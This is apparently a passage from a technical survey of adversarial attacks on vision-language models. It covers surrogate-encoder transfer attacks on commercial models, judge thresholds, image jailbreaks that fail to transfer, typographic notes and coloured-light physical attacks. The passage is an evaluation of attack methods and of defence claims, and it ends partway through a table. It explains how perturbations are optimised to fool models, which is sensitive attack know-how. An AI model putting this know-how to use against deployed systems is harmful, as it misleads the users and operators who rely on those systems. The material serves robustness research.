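Two other papers from 2026 test their defences, in their main results, only against attackers who don't know about them. One is *Beyond False Stability*, which improves how defences such as TTC decide when to act. Malik and colleagues found that false stability reverses under stronger noise, which moves the embeddings of attacked images much further than those of clean ones. Using this difference to trigger TTC raised clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2% on eight collections and left adversarial accuracy almost unchanged at 69.6%.

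The other is by Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*. Their defence adds weak and strong noise to an image and uses the difference in the embedding's response to decide how much correction to apply. On 12 collections, its robust accuracy was 58.47% at 1/255, 61.04% at 4/255 and 59.83% at 16/255, and its clean accuracy was 65.38%.

Both papers justify this threat model on the grounds that anyone can download CLIP and compute attacks on it, but an outsider usually can't see what a particular user does to an image before classifying it. This describes some attackers reasonably well. Someone who alters pictures before posting them on the web, to mislead whatever system reads them, will probably optimise them against plain CLIP. A defence that needs little compute and restores most correct answers is worth having against such a person, even if a better-informed attacker could get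 past it.

However, the code for TTC, MAC and ReACT-CLIP is public, so an attacker who suspects that a product uses one of these defences can download it and practise on it. The attacker may not even need to guess the exact defence correctly. The attack that Kim and Um built for MAC also reduced TTC from 6.8% to 2.4%, probably because the two defences work in similar ways.

A test against attackers who don't know the defence may also show only that their attack is easy to disrupt. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik and colleagues added random noise of up to 48/255 to every image, with no other defence, and adversarial accuracy rose from 0.01% to 60.5%. An attack that is so easily disrupted can't be used to distinguish a sophisticated defence from a crude one. In their LLaVA study, the same researchers found that noise helped even when the attacker averaged over random draws of it. They say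 the benefit doesn't extend to fully adaptive attackers, and recommend noise only as a practical defence against people who don't know what happens to the image at run time.

Comparisons with adversarial training are also a problem. When Xing and colleagues tested the fine-tuned TeCoA and FARE models, the attacker had the models' weights, and therefore the whole defence. When they tested TTC, the attacker had CLIP's weights but didn't know about the counterattack. Both sets of results appear in the same table, although the attacker's task was much easier against TeCoA and FARE. Xing and colleagues state their assumption about what the attacker knows and describe how an adaptive attack on TTC could work, but they report no results for one.

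### Checks for a robustness claim

A reader can often find weaknesses in a robustness claim from the figures in the paper itself. These checks draw on the advice of Carlini and colleagues and on the cases above:

- Compare robust and clean accuracy for every collection, since an average can hide an impossible result. With a larger CLIP model, MAC averaged 61.4% under attack and 67.3% on clean images, which looks normal. On pictures of aircraft, however, Kim and Um report 31.3% under attack and 28.0% without one.
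- See what happens as the budget grows. If accuracy rises, as it did for LLaVA on TextVQA, the attack has missed something. In the ReACT-CLIP results, the true figure at 16/255 can't be above the 58.47% measured at 1/255. Malik and colleagues explain that weak attacks look more like clean images and sometimes escape correction, which is also what an adaptive attacker would aim for.
- Look for a test with an enormous budget, such as the one at 127.5/255 that ATAC should have failed.
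- Check the number of attack steps, which made a large difference in the OpenFlamingo tests.
- Find out which model supplied the gradients. "White-box" sometimes means full access to the undefended model only, which makes the test a transfer attack on the defended one.
- If the defence uses random noise, rounding or a threshold, look for an attack that averages over the noise or finds a way around the blocked gradient. It is a warning sign when an attack without gradients, such as Square Attack, finds errors that PGD misses.
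- In a table that compares defences, check whether each one faced an attack designed for it. If only one did, its figure will look worse than the others for that reason alone.
- Don't compare figures from different papers without checking the set-up. For TTC under 100-step PGD at 4/255, Kim and Um report a robust accuracy of 4.3%, while *Beyond False Stability* gives 69.7%. Both used the same eight collections and CLIP models of the same size, but the models had different training data and the settings for TTC may have differed too.
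- Look for an attack by someone other than the developers. Their own adaptive test is a good start, but the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had mostly passed one.

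## Tests on commercial models reached only through their public interface

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main commercial models secret, so outside researchers mostly test these models with transfer attacks. The strongest attacks published in 2026 made leading models describe a picture chosen by the attacker instead of the one shown in about 45% to 80% of trials. Those rates depend on a fairly loose definition of success and on a perturbation budget of 16/255, at least twice that of most white-box tests above. Attempts to defeat safety training with transferred pictures have mostly failed.

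### How the attack works

A tester takes two unrelated pictures, say a clock tower and a skier. The tester then alters the clock tower, within the budget, until several open vision encoders give it nearly the same embedding as the skier. With surrogate encoders $f_1, \dots, f_J$, source picture $x$ and target picture $x_t$, the search is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} \cos\big(f_j(x+\delta),\, f_j(x_t)\big).$$

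A person still sees a clock tower in the altered picture. The tester sends the picture to the commercial model and asks for a description. The attack is targeted, so it succeeds only if the model describes a skier, and any other wrong answer, such as a lighthouse, counts as a failure.

The search runs only on the surrogates, so the change it finds can work on the commercial model only if that model's encoder responds in much the same way. That is plausible if, as suggested above, models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. In that case, a change that makes several open encoders represent an image as "skier" is likely to have the same effect on another encoder.

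The companies don't publish their encoders, so outsiders can't check this directly, but tests on open models offer some evidence. Yuan, Mao and colleagues used versions of CLIP to make their attack pictures, then tried them on six open VLMs, some with encoders from other families (*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, 2026; MLLMs are multimodal large language models, here VLMs that write text). The attack succeeded on 57% to 87% of pictures for five of the models and on 28% for the sixth, Google's Gemma 3.

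### From Bard to GPT-5.6

In 2023 Yunqing Zhao and colleagues showed that pictures altered using CLIP and a similar open model could mislead VLMs such as MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. Later that year Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tried the approach on commercial chatbots. Google's Bard misidentified the main object in 22% of their altered pictures, Microsoft's Bing Chat in 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot in 86%.

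In May 2026 Yuan and colleagues published a much larger test with 1,000 pairs of pictures and 15 models from seven companies. Three of the 15 were closed models that also appeared in the standard group, this time with extended reasoning switched on. Each model described the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o acted as judge and rated how similar the two descriptions were on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives success rates at a budget of 16/255:

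| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao's method (2023) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dong's method (2023) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| M-Attack (2025) | 23.4% | 49.2% | 26.8% |
| FOA-Attack (2025) | 27.3% | 51.3% | 30.9% |
| M-Attack-V2 (2026) | 37.9% | 64.5% | 47.5% |
| Yuan's method (2026) | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Yuan's method, model with extended reasoning | 46.1% | 74.0% | 51.0% |

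The 2023 methods succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on all six closed models in the standard group. Yuan and colleagues ran them on only 100 pairs, so the true rate behind a 0% result could be as high as about 3%.

Extended reasoning changed the results by less than 3 points, about as much as they vary between repeated runs. This makes sense, because the encoder misreads the picture before the language model starts to reason. If the language model receives the vectors of a skier, longer reasoning will still be about a skier.

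In October 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues reported higher rates in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They had tested their attack that August on five recently released models, again with 1,000 pairs and a budget of 16/255. It succeeded on 55.7% to 61.4% of pairs for three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The mean across the five models was 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier attack they tested.

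Jia's attack averaged 75.0% on six slightly older commercial models and 66.7% on the five newer ones. Much of the drop comes from the mix of models tested rather than from progress by the companies, since three of the five newer models are from OpenAI, whose models were the hardest to fool in both groups. If each company counts equally, the mean falls only from 75.0% to 71.9%.

### How published attacks age

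The drop in success rate from 22% on Bard to 0% on today's models overstates how much less effective the 2023 methods have become, because the attacker's task also changed. Dong and colleagues counted any misidentified main object as a success, whereas Yuan and colleagues required a description of one particular other picture.

Zhao's method still works on some open models. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) found that it succeeded on up to 47% of pictures for LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, and up to 48% for GLM-4.1V, from 2025. Its success rate never exceeded 4% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The target model's age therefore doesn't fully explain whether the method works, and the encoder the model uses probably matters more.

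Results for M-Attack show more clearly how an attack's success rate can fall on newer models. In 2025 its developers reported success rates of over 90% on GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, got 91.2% on GPT-4o when they counted scores above 0.3 as successes. With the same cut-off, Yuan and colleagues got 55.4% on GPT-5.4. The two groups used different pictures, so the size of the drop is approximate.

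Yuan's attack scored 75.4% on GPT-5.4 with that cut-off, so newer attacks have recovered much of the lost success rate. It isn't clear that the companies deliberately defended against M-Attack. A new encoder or a different way of resizing uploaded pictures could weaken an old attack by accident. Jia and colleagues have released their code, so others can rerun the attack as models change.

An old success rate is therefore poor evidence about a current model. Similarly, if a company tests its new model with M-Attack alone and finds a low success rate, it has learned only that the model resists M-Attack. A newer attack may still succeed twice as often.

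### What the judge counts as a success

Suppose the target picture shows a skier and the model describes it as "a man in a red jacket skiing down a steep slope". For three altered pictures, the model gives these descriptions (the examples and scores are made up):

| Description of the altered picture | Judge's score | Success above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "People outdoors on a winter day" | 0.4 | yes | no | no |
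| "A skier standing near some trees" | 0.7 | yes | yes | no |
| "A man in red skiing down a steep hill" | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |

The same three answers give a success rate of 100%, 67% or 33%. The judge's instructions in Yuan's test define a score of 1.0 as nearly identical in meaning, 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, and 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar".

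Yuan and colleagues report their results at four thresholds, which makes it possible to see how much depends on this choice:

| Score must exceed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

The attack's measured success rate on GPT-5.4 ranges from three in four to one in 26, depending on the score threshold for counting a success. Nearly a third of the pairs score between 0.3 and 0.5, so moving the threshold across that range changes the result more than most new attack methods do. The methods rank in mostly the same order at all four thresholds, so the test is better for ranking attacks than for estimating how often they would matter in practice.

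Two descriptions of the same unaltered picture may differ in wording and detail, and some such pairs would score below 0.9, so the figures at 0.9 aren't the "true" success rates. To interpret them, a reader would need to know how high such pairs usually score. A score of 0.6 is enough to count as a failure for many purposes. For example, a shop's search tool has failed if it takes a clock tower for some sort of skiing scene, regardless of how it describes the jacket.

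The threshold also leaves out errors that harm the user without helping anyone. If the model describes the altered clock tower as a lighthouse, the score is low and the attack counts as a failure. The share of pictures the models got wrong in any way must therefore be at least as high as the share for which they described the target.

Yuan and colleagues also used a check that depends less on the judge's similarity ratings. GPT-4o picked up to three main nouns from the description of each target picture, and a program looked for those nouns or their synonyms in the description of the altered one. On 100 pairs, at least one noun appeared for 73% of pictures with GPT-5.4 and 92% with Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them appeared for 20% and 28%, respectively. A single shared noun can be weak evidence because many unrelated pictures contain a person or a tree, so this check leaves about the same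 range of uncertainty as the similarity scores.

### How often the judge is wrong

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared the judge with three human annotators, who looked at 300 descriptions from GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and decided, without seeing the judge's verdicts, whether each matched the target. A majority of the annotators accepted 77.7% of the descriptions, and the judge accepted 79.3% with a threshold of 0.3. The judge agreed with the majority on 93.7% of the descriptions.

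The overall rates are so close partly because the judge's errors cancelled out. The percentages imply that it accepted 12 descriptions that people rejected and rejected 7 that people accepted. People rejected only 67 of the 300 descriptions, and the judge accepted about 18% of those 67. That error rate would matter much more for an attack that usually fails.

The human check also suggests that the 0.5 threshold isn't especially lenient. For GPT-5, a threshold of 0.3 gave nearly the same success rate as the annotators' judgments. With a closely related version of the attack, raising the threshold to 0.5 lowered the rate from 97% to 69%. However, annotators can be lenient too, and the comparison doesn't show how people would have judged the answers if asked whether the two descriptions were nearly identical.

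One result in Yuan's tables suggests that something other than the attack can produce a high score. With a threshold of 0.3, four older methods succeeded on at most 11% of pictures for 11 of the 12 models Yuan and colleagues tested them on, but on 54% to 68% for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was also the open model that best resisted the strong attacks, so the four weak ones are unlikely to have worked this well on it. More likely, Gemma often gave similar descriptions of both pictures for some other reason, or the judge scored descriptions written in its style too highly.

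The tester can settle this with a simple control, by having the model describe the unaltered source picture and comparing that description with the description of the target. Any "successes" in this test were not caused by the attack. Schlarmann and Hein's randomly reassigned captions served a similar purpose.

All of this assumes that the judge makes honest mistakes, although an attacker can sometimes manipulate a judge as well.

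### A budget of 16/255

At 16/255, the example pixel from the start of the report could take 22,869 colours, about six times as many as at 8/255. Changes of this size often show up as a faint texture on a clear sky or a plain wall, which many people would mistake for poor image compression.

The results depend heavily on this budget. When Yuan and colleagues varied it on 100 pairs, the average success rate across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. With full access to OpenFlamingo, Schlarmann and Hein made the model output a short target sentence for every picture at 4/255. The two studies used models of different ages and had different aims, but comparing them gives some idea of how much less an attacker can do without the weights.

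An attack can look much more successful when it isn't held to the budget for changes to the picture. Jia and colleagues ran AdvDiffVLM, an older method, with its original settings, which don't limit changes to 16/255. It succeeded on 11.2% of pictures for GPT-5.4 and 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Yuan and colleagues held it to 16/255, its success rates were 0% and 1%.

Simple processing of the picture before the model reads it sometimes makes attacks less successful. In a test on 100 pairs, Yuan's attack succeeded about as often after JPEG compression as without it. After a mild blur, it succeeded on 29% of pictures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3% for GPT-5.4, compared with 82% and 43% in a test on 100 pairs without the blur. Jia and colleagues tried six kinds of processing on six commercial models. The most effective, a neural network that cleans up images, lowered their attack's mean success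 rate from 85.5% to 58.7%.

As with the run-time defences above, an attacker who expected blurring could include it in the search. Blurring would also remove detail that a model needs to read small print.

### Do repeated tests agree?

Three groups ran some of the same attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a budget of 16/255 and GPT-4o as the judge:

| Attack | Yuan and colleagues, threshold 0.5 | Jia and colleagues, threshold 0.5 | Yuan and colleagues, threshold 0.3 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, threshold 0.3 |
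|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 42.1% | 42.5% | 77.0% | 9.0% |
| FOA-Attack | 49.2% | 47.4% | 82.2% | 20.0% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 62.9% | 63.0% | 87.3% | not tested |

Yuan's and Jia's results are very close for tests by separate groups. Their results for GPT-5.4 are also within about 2 points of each other, so it is unlikely that either group made a serious mistake in running these older attacks.

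Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results are very different. In their test on 100 pairs, M-Attack succeeded on 96% of pictures for GPT-5 and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for the Claude result is 4.8% to 16.2%, so chance can't explain the gap between 9% and 77%. The ranking of the companies also changes. Claude looks far more robust than GPT-5 in this test, but Yuan and colleagues found GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 harder to fool than Claude.

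The groups may have used different surrogates or prepared the pictures differently. They may also have tested different systems under the same name, since a company can update a model, or the software that resizes pictures for it, without changing the name. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's figures for Claude are close to those that Lu and colleagues found for an earlier Claude model (14.5% for M-Attack and 18.0% for FOA-Attack), which is consistent with a difference in the systems but doesn't prove one.

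Yuan and colleagues don't give test dates or version numbers for the closed models, so nobody can now establish which versions they tested. Stored responses, like those released with *VisInject*, would let others check the scoring, but not repeat the test on a model that its owner has since changed or withdrawn.

Success rates also depend on which pictures are used. Jia's attack averaged 85.5% success on six commercial models with 100 pairs, but 75.0% on the same models with 1,000. Two older attacks also scored about 10 percentage points higher on the 100 pairs, so those pairs were probably easier. If a new attack scores 85% on 100 pairs and an older paper reports 75% for another attack on 1,000, the new one may be no better.

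Nearly all these tests ask the model only to describe the picture. The wording seems to matter little, since Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried four versions and found differences of at most 3 points. But asking for a description makes it easy for the false subject to appear in the answer. Yuan and colleagues say they haven't tested whether their gains hold for specific questions or longer conversations, and their method isn't meant for screenshots and other pictures full of text.

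### Why pictures that defeat safety training rarely transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for a single picture that would make a VLM give useful answers to many kinds of harmful requests, and that would also work on models other than the one they used to make it. They studied more than 40 open VLMs and no commercial ones.

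Researchers with full access used pictures to make every VLM they attacked give harmful answers, whether or not its language model had had safety training. But the pictures had little or no effect on other VLMs, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. A picture made to work on eight VLMs at once affected all eight but none of the others.

The researchers found that the pictures transferred only between near-copies. In one test, the target VLMs started from the same weights as the model used to make the picture and were trained on all of its data plus some more. The picture raised their score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made on. When the researchers made a picture by attacking eight VLMs very similar to the target, it worked almost as well as a direct attack. An outsider is unlikely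 to have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

At first sight, this contradicts the high success rates on commercial models. The two kinds of test differ in several ways, though:

| | Tests of misperception | Schaeffer's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | description of a different picture | useful answers to harmful requests |
| Model used in the search | vision encoders | whole VLMs |
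| One picture must work for | one request for a description | many different harmful requests |
| Limit on changes | usually 16/255 | none |
| Targets | commercial and open models | open models only |

The looser limit should have made Schaeffer's task easier, so it can't explain the failure. The need for one picture to work across many requests might explain it, but other results suggest that this isn't enough. Lu and colleagues looked for a single pattern of changes that would make almost any picture look like a chosen target. On pictures not used in the search, the pattern succeeded 61.7% of the time for GPT-4o, 56.7% for Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% for Claude, with a threshold of 0.3. The comparison is imperfect because their pattern had to work across many pictures, whereas Schaeffer's picture had to work across many requests, but their result does show that a reusable attack can transfer.

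The intended effect is probably the main difference. A misperception attack only has to make the encoder represent the image as a skier, for example. Every VLM's language model has learned to describe a skier when its own encoder represents one, so the rest of the system passes the error on. No ordinary picture represents "answer harmful requests", so an attack with that aim has to find vectors that push one particular language model into that behaviour, and the same vectors may have no effect on another.

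Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a mathematical version of this argument. Take two models that always give the same output for the same input but store information internally in different ways, as if someone had rotated all the internal vectors of one to get the other. A change to the input affects both equally. A change to the internal vectors that does the most damage to the first model usually does very little to the second. If the vectors have $H$ numbers and the rotation is random, the effect on the second model, as a share of the effect on the first, has an average size of about

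$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

For $H$ = 4,096, a common size in language models, this is about 1.2%. The change is also equally likely to push the second model in the intended direction or the opposite one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that, for the language model inside a VLM, text is the real input and a picture acts more like a change to its internal vectors. Their experiments on open VLMs fit this view. Text designed to defeat one VLM's safety training worked on other VLMs at rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Pictures designed to do the same transferred only when the VLMs' vectors for images were closely aligned.

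This would be too broad as a rule about all image attacks, since altered images clearly do transfer between models when the aim is misperception. It works better as an explanation of Schaeffer's result. The high success rates of Yuan's and Jia's attacks suggest that different VLMs recognize a skier in similar enough ways for the attacks to transfer, but that this similarity doesn't extend to whatever makes a particular language model drop its safety training.

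Gupta's paper isn't an independent replication of Schaeffer's, because the two groups share some members. Gupta and colleagues do cite an independent one, by Javier Rando and colleagues, who also failed in 2024 to transfer such pictures between VLMs. Two failures are decent evidence that transferring them is hard with the methods of that time. But attacks that cause misperception have improved enormously since 2023, and attacks on safety training could improve too. Schaeffer and colleagues lacked the computing resources to try more sophisticated searches, and they explicitly don't claim that transferable attacks are impossible.

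## Tests with written words, unusual photographs and physical scenes

The attacks described so far alter the image file, usually so slightly that people hardly notice. Other tests use images that a camera could capture without editing, such as an odd photograph, an object with a handwritten note beside it, or a scene with a patch of coloured light. Misleading a model this way doesn't require access to its weights or to the image file.

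Written words still mislead many open models badly, but they misled the best commercial models tested in 2025 much less often. Results from such tests are harder to interpret than those from pixel attacks because no perturbation budget limits the change and an answer scored as an error is sometimes correct.

### The apple marked "iPod"

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined individual units inside CLIP and found that some respond to the same idea in different forms. One unit responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$".

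Written words and symbols can easily fool CLIP. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that CLIP labelled an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod, and a poodle covered in dollar signs as a piggy bank. OpenAI named these typographic attacks and noted that they need only pen and paper.

CLIP probably learned to read because words in web pictures, such as those on book covers and shop signs, often reappear in the captions. Its embedding of the apple therefore reflects both the fruit and the word "iPod". Others soon found that better-worded captions made the error much rarer, which suggests that the embedding represented the fruit even when CLIP chose the wrong caption. The error arises when the user offers only "apple" and "iPod" as captions and the word outweighs the fruit.

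### How strong the effect still is

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,162 photographs of objects, each with an unrelated word on a sticky note beside it. Nine people took the photographs with different phones. The researchers also made two edited versions of each photograph, one with the writing painted over and one with the same word typed back in.

The model classifies the image as either the object or the written word. In one example, it gives "taxi" a probability of 87.6% for a clock with a note that reads "taxi". With CLIP's usual scaling factor of about 100, the similarity score for "taxi" only has to be 0.02 higher than the score for "clock" to produce that probability.

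| Model | Writing painted over | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
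| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so OpenAI's CLIP does worse than chance, choosing the note's label about twice as often as the object's. LLaVA uses the same encoder, but its largest version gets 85% right, so the encoder must still pass on enough information about the object for a good language model to use. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did worse than the 4-billion one. When Westerhoff and colleagues gave LLaVA an encoder that the notes had misled less often, LLaVA's robustness didn't clearly improve.

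Models with the same ViT-B/16 design scored between 68% and 92% on the handwritten notes, depending on their training data. One of the weaker models, at 71%, was trained on pictures that OpenAI's CLIP had selected as good matches for their captions. A model that can read tends to favour pictures with the caption's words printed on them, so this selection may have passed CLIP's weakness on to the new model.

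Typed words are easier to produce than handwritten notes, and Westerhoff and colleagues consider them a reliable substitute. For matching models with high accuracy on the painted-over photographs, typed and handwritten versions gave the same outcome for about 85% of pictures. But typed words exaggerate the effect in matching models. Across all 99 the researchers tested, mean accuracy fell by 26 points with handwriting and 36 with typed words.

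The commercial models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates may not apply to current models. But the weakness still existed in mid-2026. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces it to parts of the vision encoder that mainly encode text. Adjusting those parts without retraining made several recent VLMs substantially better at answering questions about pictures with misleading words.

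*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 300 pictures in which two texts share the same space, one drawn in thin outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people read both texts correctly in 96% of the pictures. The models mostly read the outlined text well, but none read more than 1% of the shaded texts, even when the prompt explained where to look.

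When the researchers shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines vanished and the models read 94% to 100% of the shaded texts. The models could therefore read the shaded letters when there were no outlines to compete with them. The test shows that a person and a model can take different messages from the same picture, though all the pictures use one style of lettering. It isn't a typographic attack, because the models read text that was there. Words in pictures can also act as instructions to AI agents, which the next section covers.

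### Photographs that one classifier got wrong

Natural adversarial examples are unedited photographs that most people recognise but models misclassify. The standard collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs in 200 classes. Its makers gathered pictures from sites such as Flickr and kept those that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, got wrong while giving the right class a probability below 15%. People classify about 90% of them correctly, so even a very good model may not reach 100%.

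This selection biases comparisons between models. Suppose classifiers A and B are equally accurate, and each misclassifies 200 of the same 1,000 photographs, including 80 that both get wrong. If a tester keeps only the 200 photographs that A misclassified, A scores 0% on them and B scores 60% (120/200). Keeping only B's errors would reverse the scores.

ResNet-50's low score on ImageNet-A therefore results from how the dataset's makers chose the pictures. Models that resemble ResNet-50 are also at a disadvantage because they tend to make the same errors. ImageNet-A is more useful for comparing models that are all about equally different from ResNet-50, or for tracking one model across versions.

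### An audit across three tasks

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on such pictures. The models were four versions of CLIP, six adversarially fine-tuned versions of it (four FARE and two TeCoA), and four versions each of SigLIP 2, PaliGemma 2 (which has a SigLIP encoder) and BLIP-2. The tasks were classification, question answering and segmentation (marking the pixels that belong to a named object).

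| Task | Ordinary pictures | Pictures with misleading words | Other difficult pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | ImageNet | RTA-100 (real notes and labels), ImageNet with typed words | ImageNet-A, generated animals |
| Segmentation | PhraseCut | PhraseCut with typed words | ImageNet-A and generated animals, outlined by software |
| Question answering | VQAv2 | VQAv2 with typed words | ImageNet-A and generated animals, with questions and answers by GPT-4o |

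The researchers made the animal pictures using a program that evolved descriptions such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". An image generator drew pictures from each description, and the program kept and recombined the descriptions whose pictures a classifier misclassified most often.

Standard CLIP classified only 38.25% of the generated animals correctly. The adversarially fine-tuned versions scored 31.6% on the real notes and labels and 34.17% on ImageNet-A, both worse than standard CLIP. SigLIP 2 was the most robust overall in all three tasks. In segmentation, misleading words affected BLIP-2 relatively little, but it marked objects poorly with or without them. In question answering, BLIP-2 was more robust with the language model FLAN-T5 than with OPT.

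The result for the fine-tuned models is the most useful for choosing an encoder. Adversarial training protected CLIP against small pixel changes in the tests described earlier, but it evidently doesn't protect against a sticker with the wrong word on it. A likely reason is that such training preserves coarse shapes, including large letters.

SigLIP 2's lead is plausible, since the older SigLIP also beat CLIP on the sticky-note test when both were trained on the same data. The size of the lead is less certain. The search for difficult animal pictures targeted a particular classifier, so similar models are at a disadvantage, just as ResNet-50 is on ImageNet-A. In question answering, the models also used different language components, so the scores don't isolate the encoder's effect.

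### Coloured light on real objects

Physical tests are older than VLMs. In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues printed a sticker that made classifiers label images as a toaster. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a triangle of coloured light. They call their method the first physical attack on VLMs, but CLIP had already failed on photographs of handwritten notes in 2021.

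They began with a digital version, in which nine numbers describe the triangle: two for its position, one for its size, three for its colour and three for the angles of its corners. A genetic algorithm tries many triangles, keeps those that most reduce the model's confidence in the right answer, and combines and varies them. It uses the model's probabilities but no gradients. The triangle is half transparent and covers at most about 5% of a square picture.

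The researchers tested four CLIP-type models on 300 photographs of everyday scenes, with 80 possible labels. The table compares the triangle with the strongest earlier lighting attack they tried:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Earlier lighting attack | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 84% | 36% |
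| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 51% | 11% |

Images designed to fool a CLIP encoder also misled larger models that use the same type of encoder. As judged by GPT-4, LLaVA-1.5's share of correct answers to questions fell from 68% to 24%, and LLaVA-1.6's from 64% to 26%. Caption scores fell less, from 78.6% to 56.2% for LLaVA-1.5. A caption can still be mostly right when it misidentifies one object, but the same mistake makes the answer to a question about that object wrong.

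For the physical test, Zhao, Hu and colleagues filmed real objects with a phone on a tripod and ran the search on frames from the video. They then projected the resulting triangle with a torch, a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cutout, filmed the scene again for 5 to 7 seconds, and measured the share of frames that the model misclassified. Some models failed on these videos too. LLaVA, BLIP and OpenFlamingo also gave wrong answers about lit scenes, such as calling a backpack a vase.

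However, the models ranked differently in the physical test. OpenAI's CLIP had been the easiest to fool digitally, but the physical attack had one of its lower success rates against it, and the model's attention stayed mostly on the object. EVA-CLIP, the most robust of the four in the digital test, was among those that failed more often. A digital ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model would be most robust under real light.

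One reason for the gap is that a digital triangle can darken the image, whereas a torch can only add light. A half-transparent black triangle, for example, lowers a colour value of 200 to 100. The physical search was also limited to the colours of the available plastic sheets, and a cutout never lands exactly where the program put the triangle.

The size of the gap is hard to quantify because the digital test counts separate photographs, while the physical test counts video frames. A 6-second video at 30 frames a second has 180 frames, but they all show one object under one light, so a 90% success rate within the video is weak evidence of how many other objects would be affected. Filming more objects would help more than filming for longer. A tester should also film each object with a randomly chosen triangle, to separate the effect of the search from the effect of any bright patch.

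### Test images from generative models

Researchers now also use image generators and VLMs to make test pictures for ordinary classifiers. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, wanted pictures that still clearly show a particular subject, such as one person's teapot, while the classifier reports something else. Earlier methods of this kind often distorted the subject, so they put a second object in the background, which they call the carrier, to absorb much of the change. The process has four steps:

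1. An image generator called FLUX, adapted to a few photographs of the subject, draws it in a new scene.
2. A segmentation model marks the subject's outline, and FLUX fills the background with a scene that contains the carrier.
3. ResNet-50 checks the carrier. If the carrier's class isn't among its ten likeliest answers, a VLM called Qwen2.5-VL inspects the picture and may rewrite the request.
4. FLUX partly redraws the picture, and in the last 15 steps a program uses ResNet-50's gradients to push the picture towards the target class.

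One of the method's three versions combines the second and fourth steps. The researchers used 20 subjects and 30 target classes, for 600 pairs, and tried three types of carrier. If the target is "ambulance", the carrier may be a minivan, a minivan with some features of an ambulance, or an actual ambulance.

They then showed the finished pictures to five other classifiers: ResNet-101, VGG-19, Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. Here an attack succeeded if the target was among a classifier's five likeliest answers out of 1,000, which is a lenient standard. The figures with a carrier are averages over the three versions:

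| Carrier | ResNet-50: target ranked first | Other five: target in top five | Other five: target in top five before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
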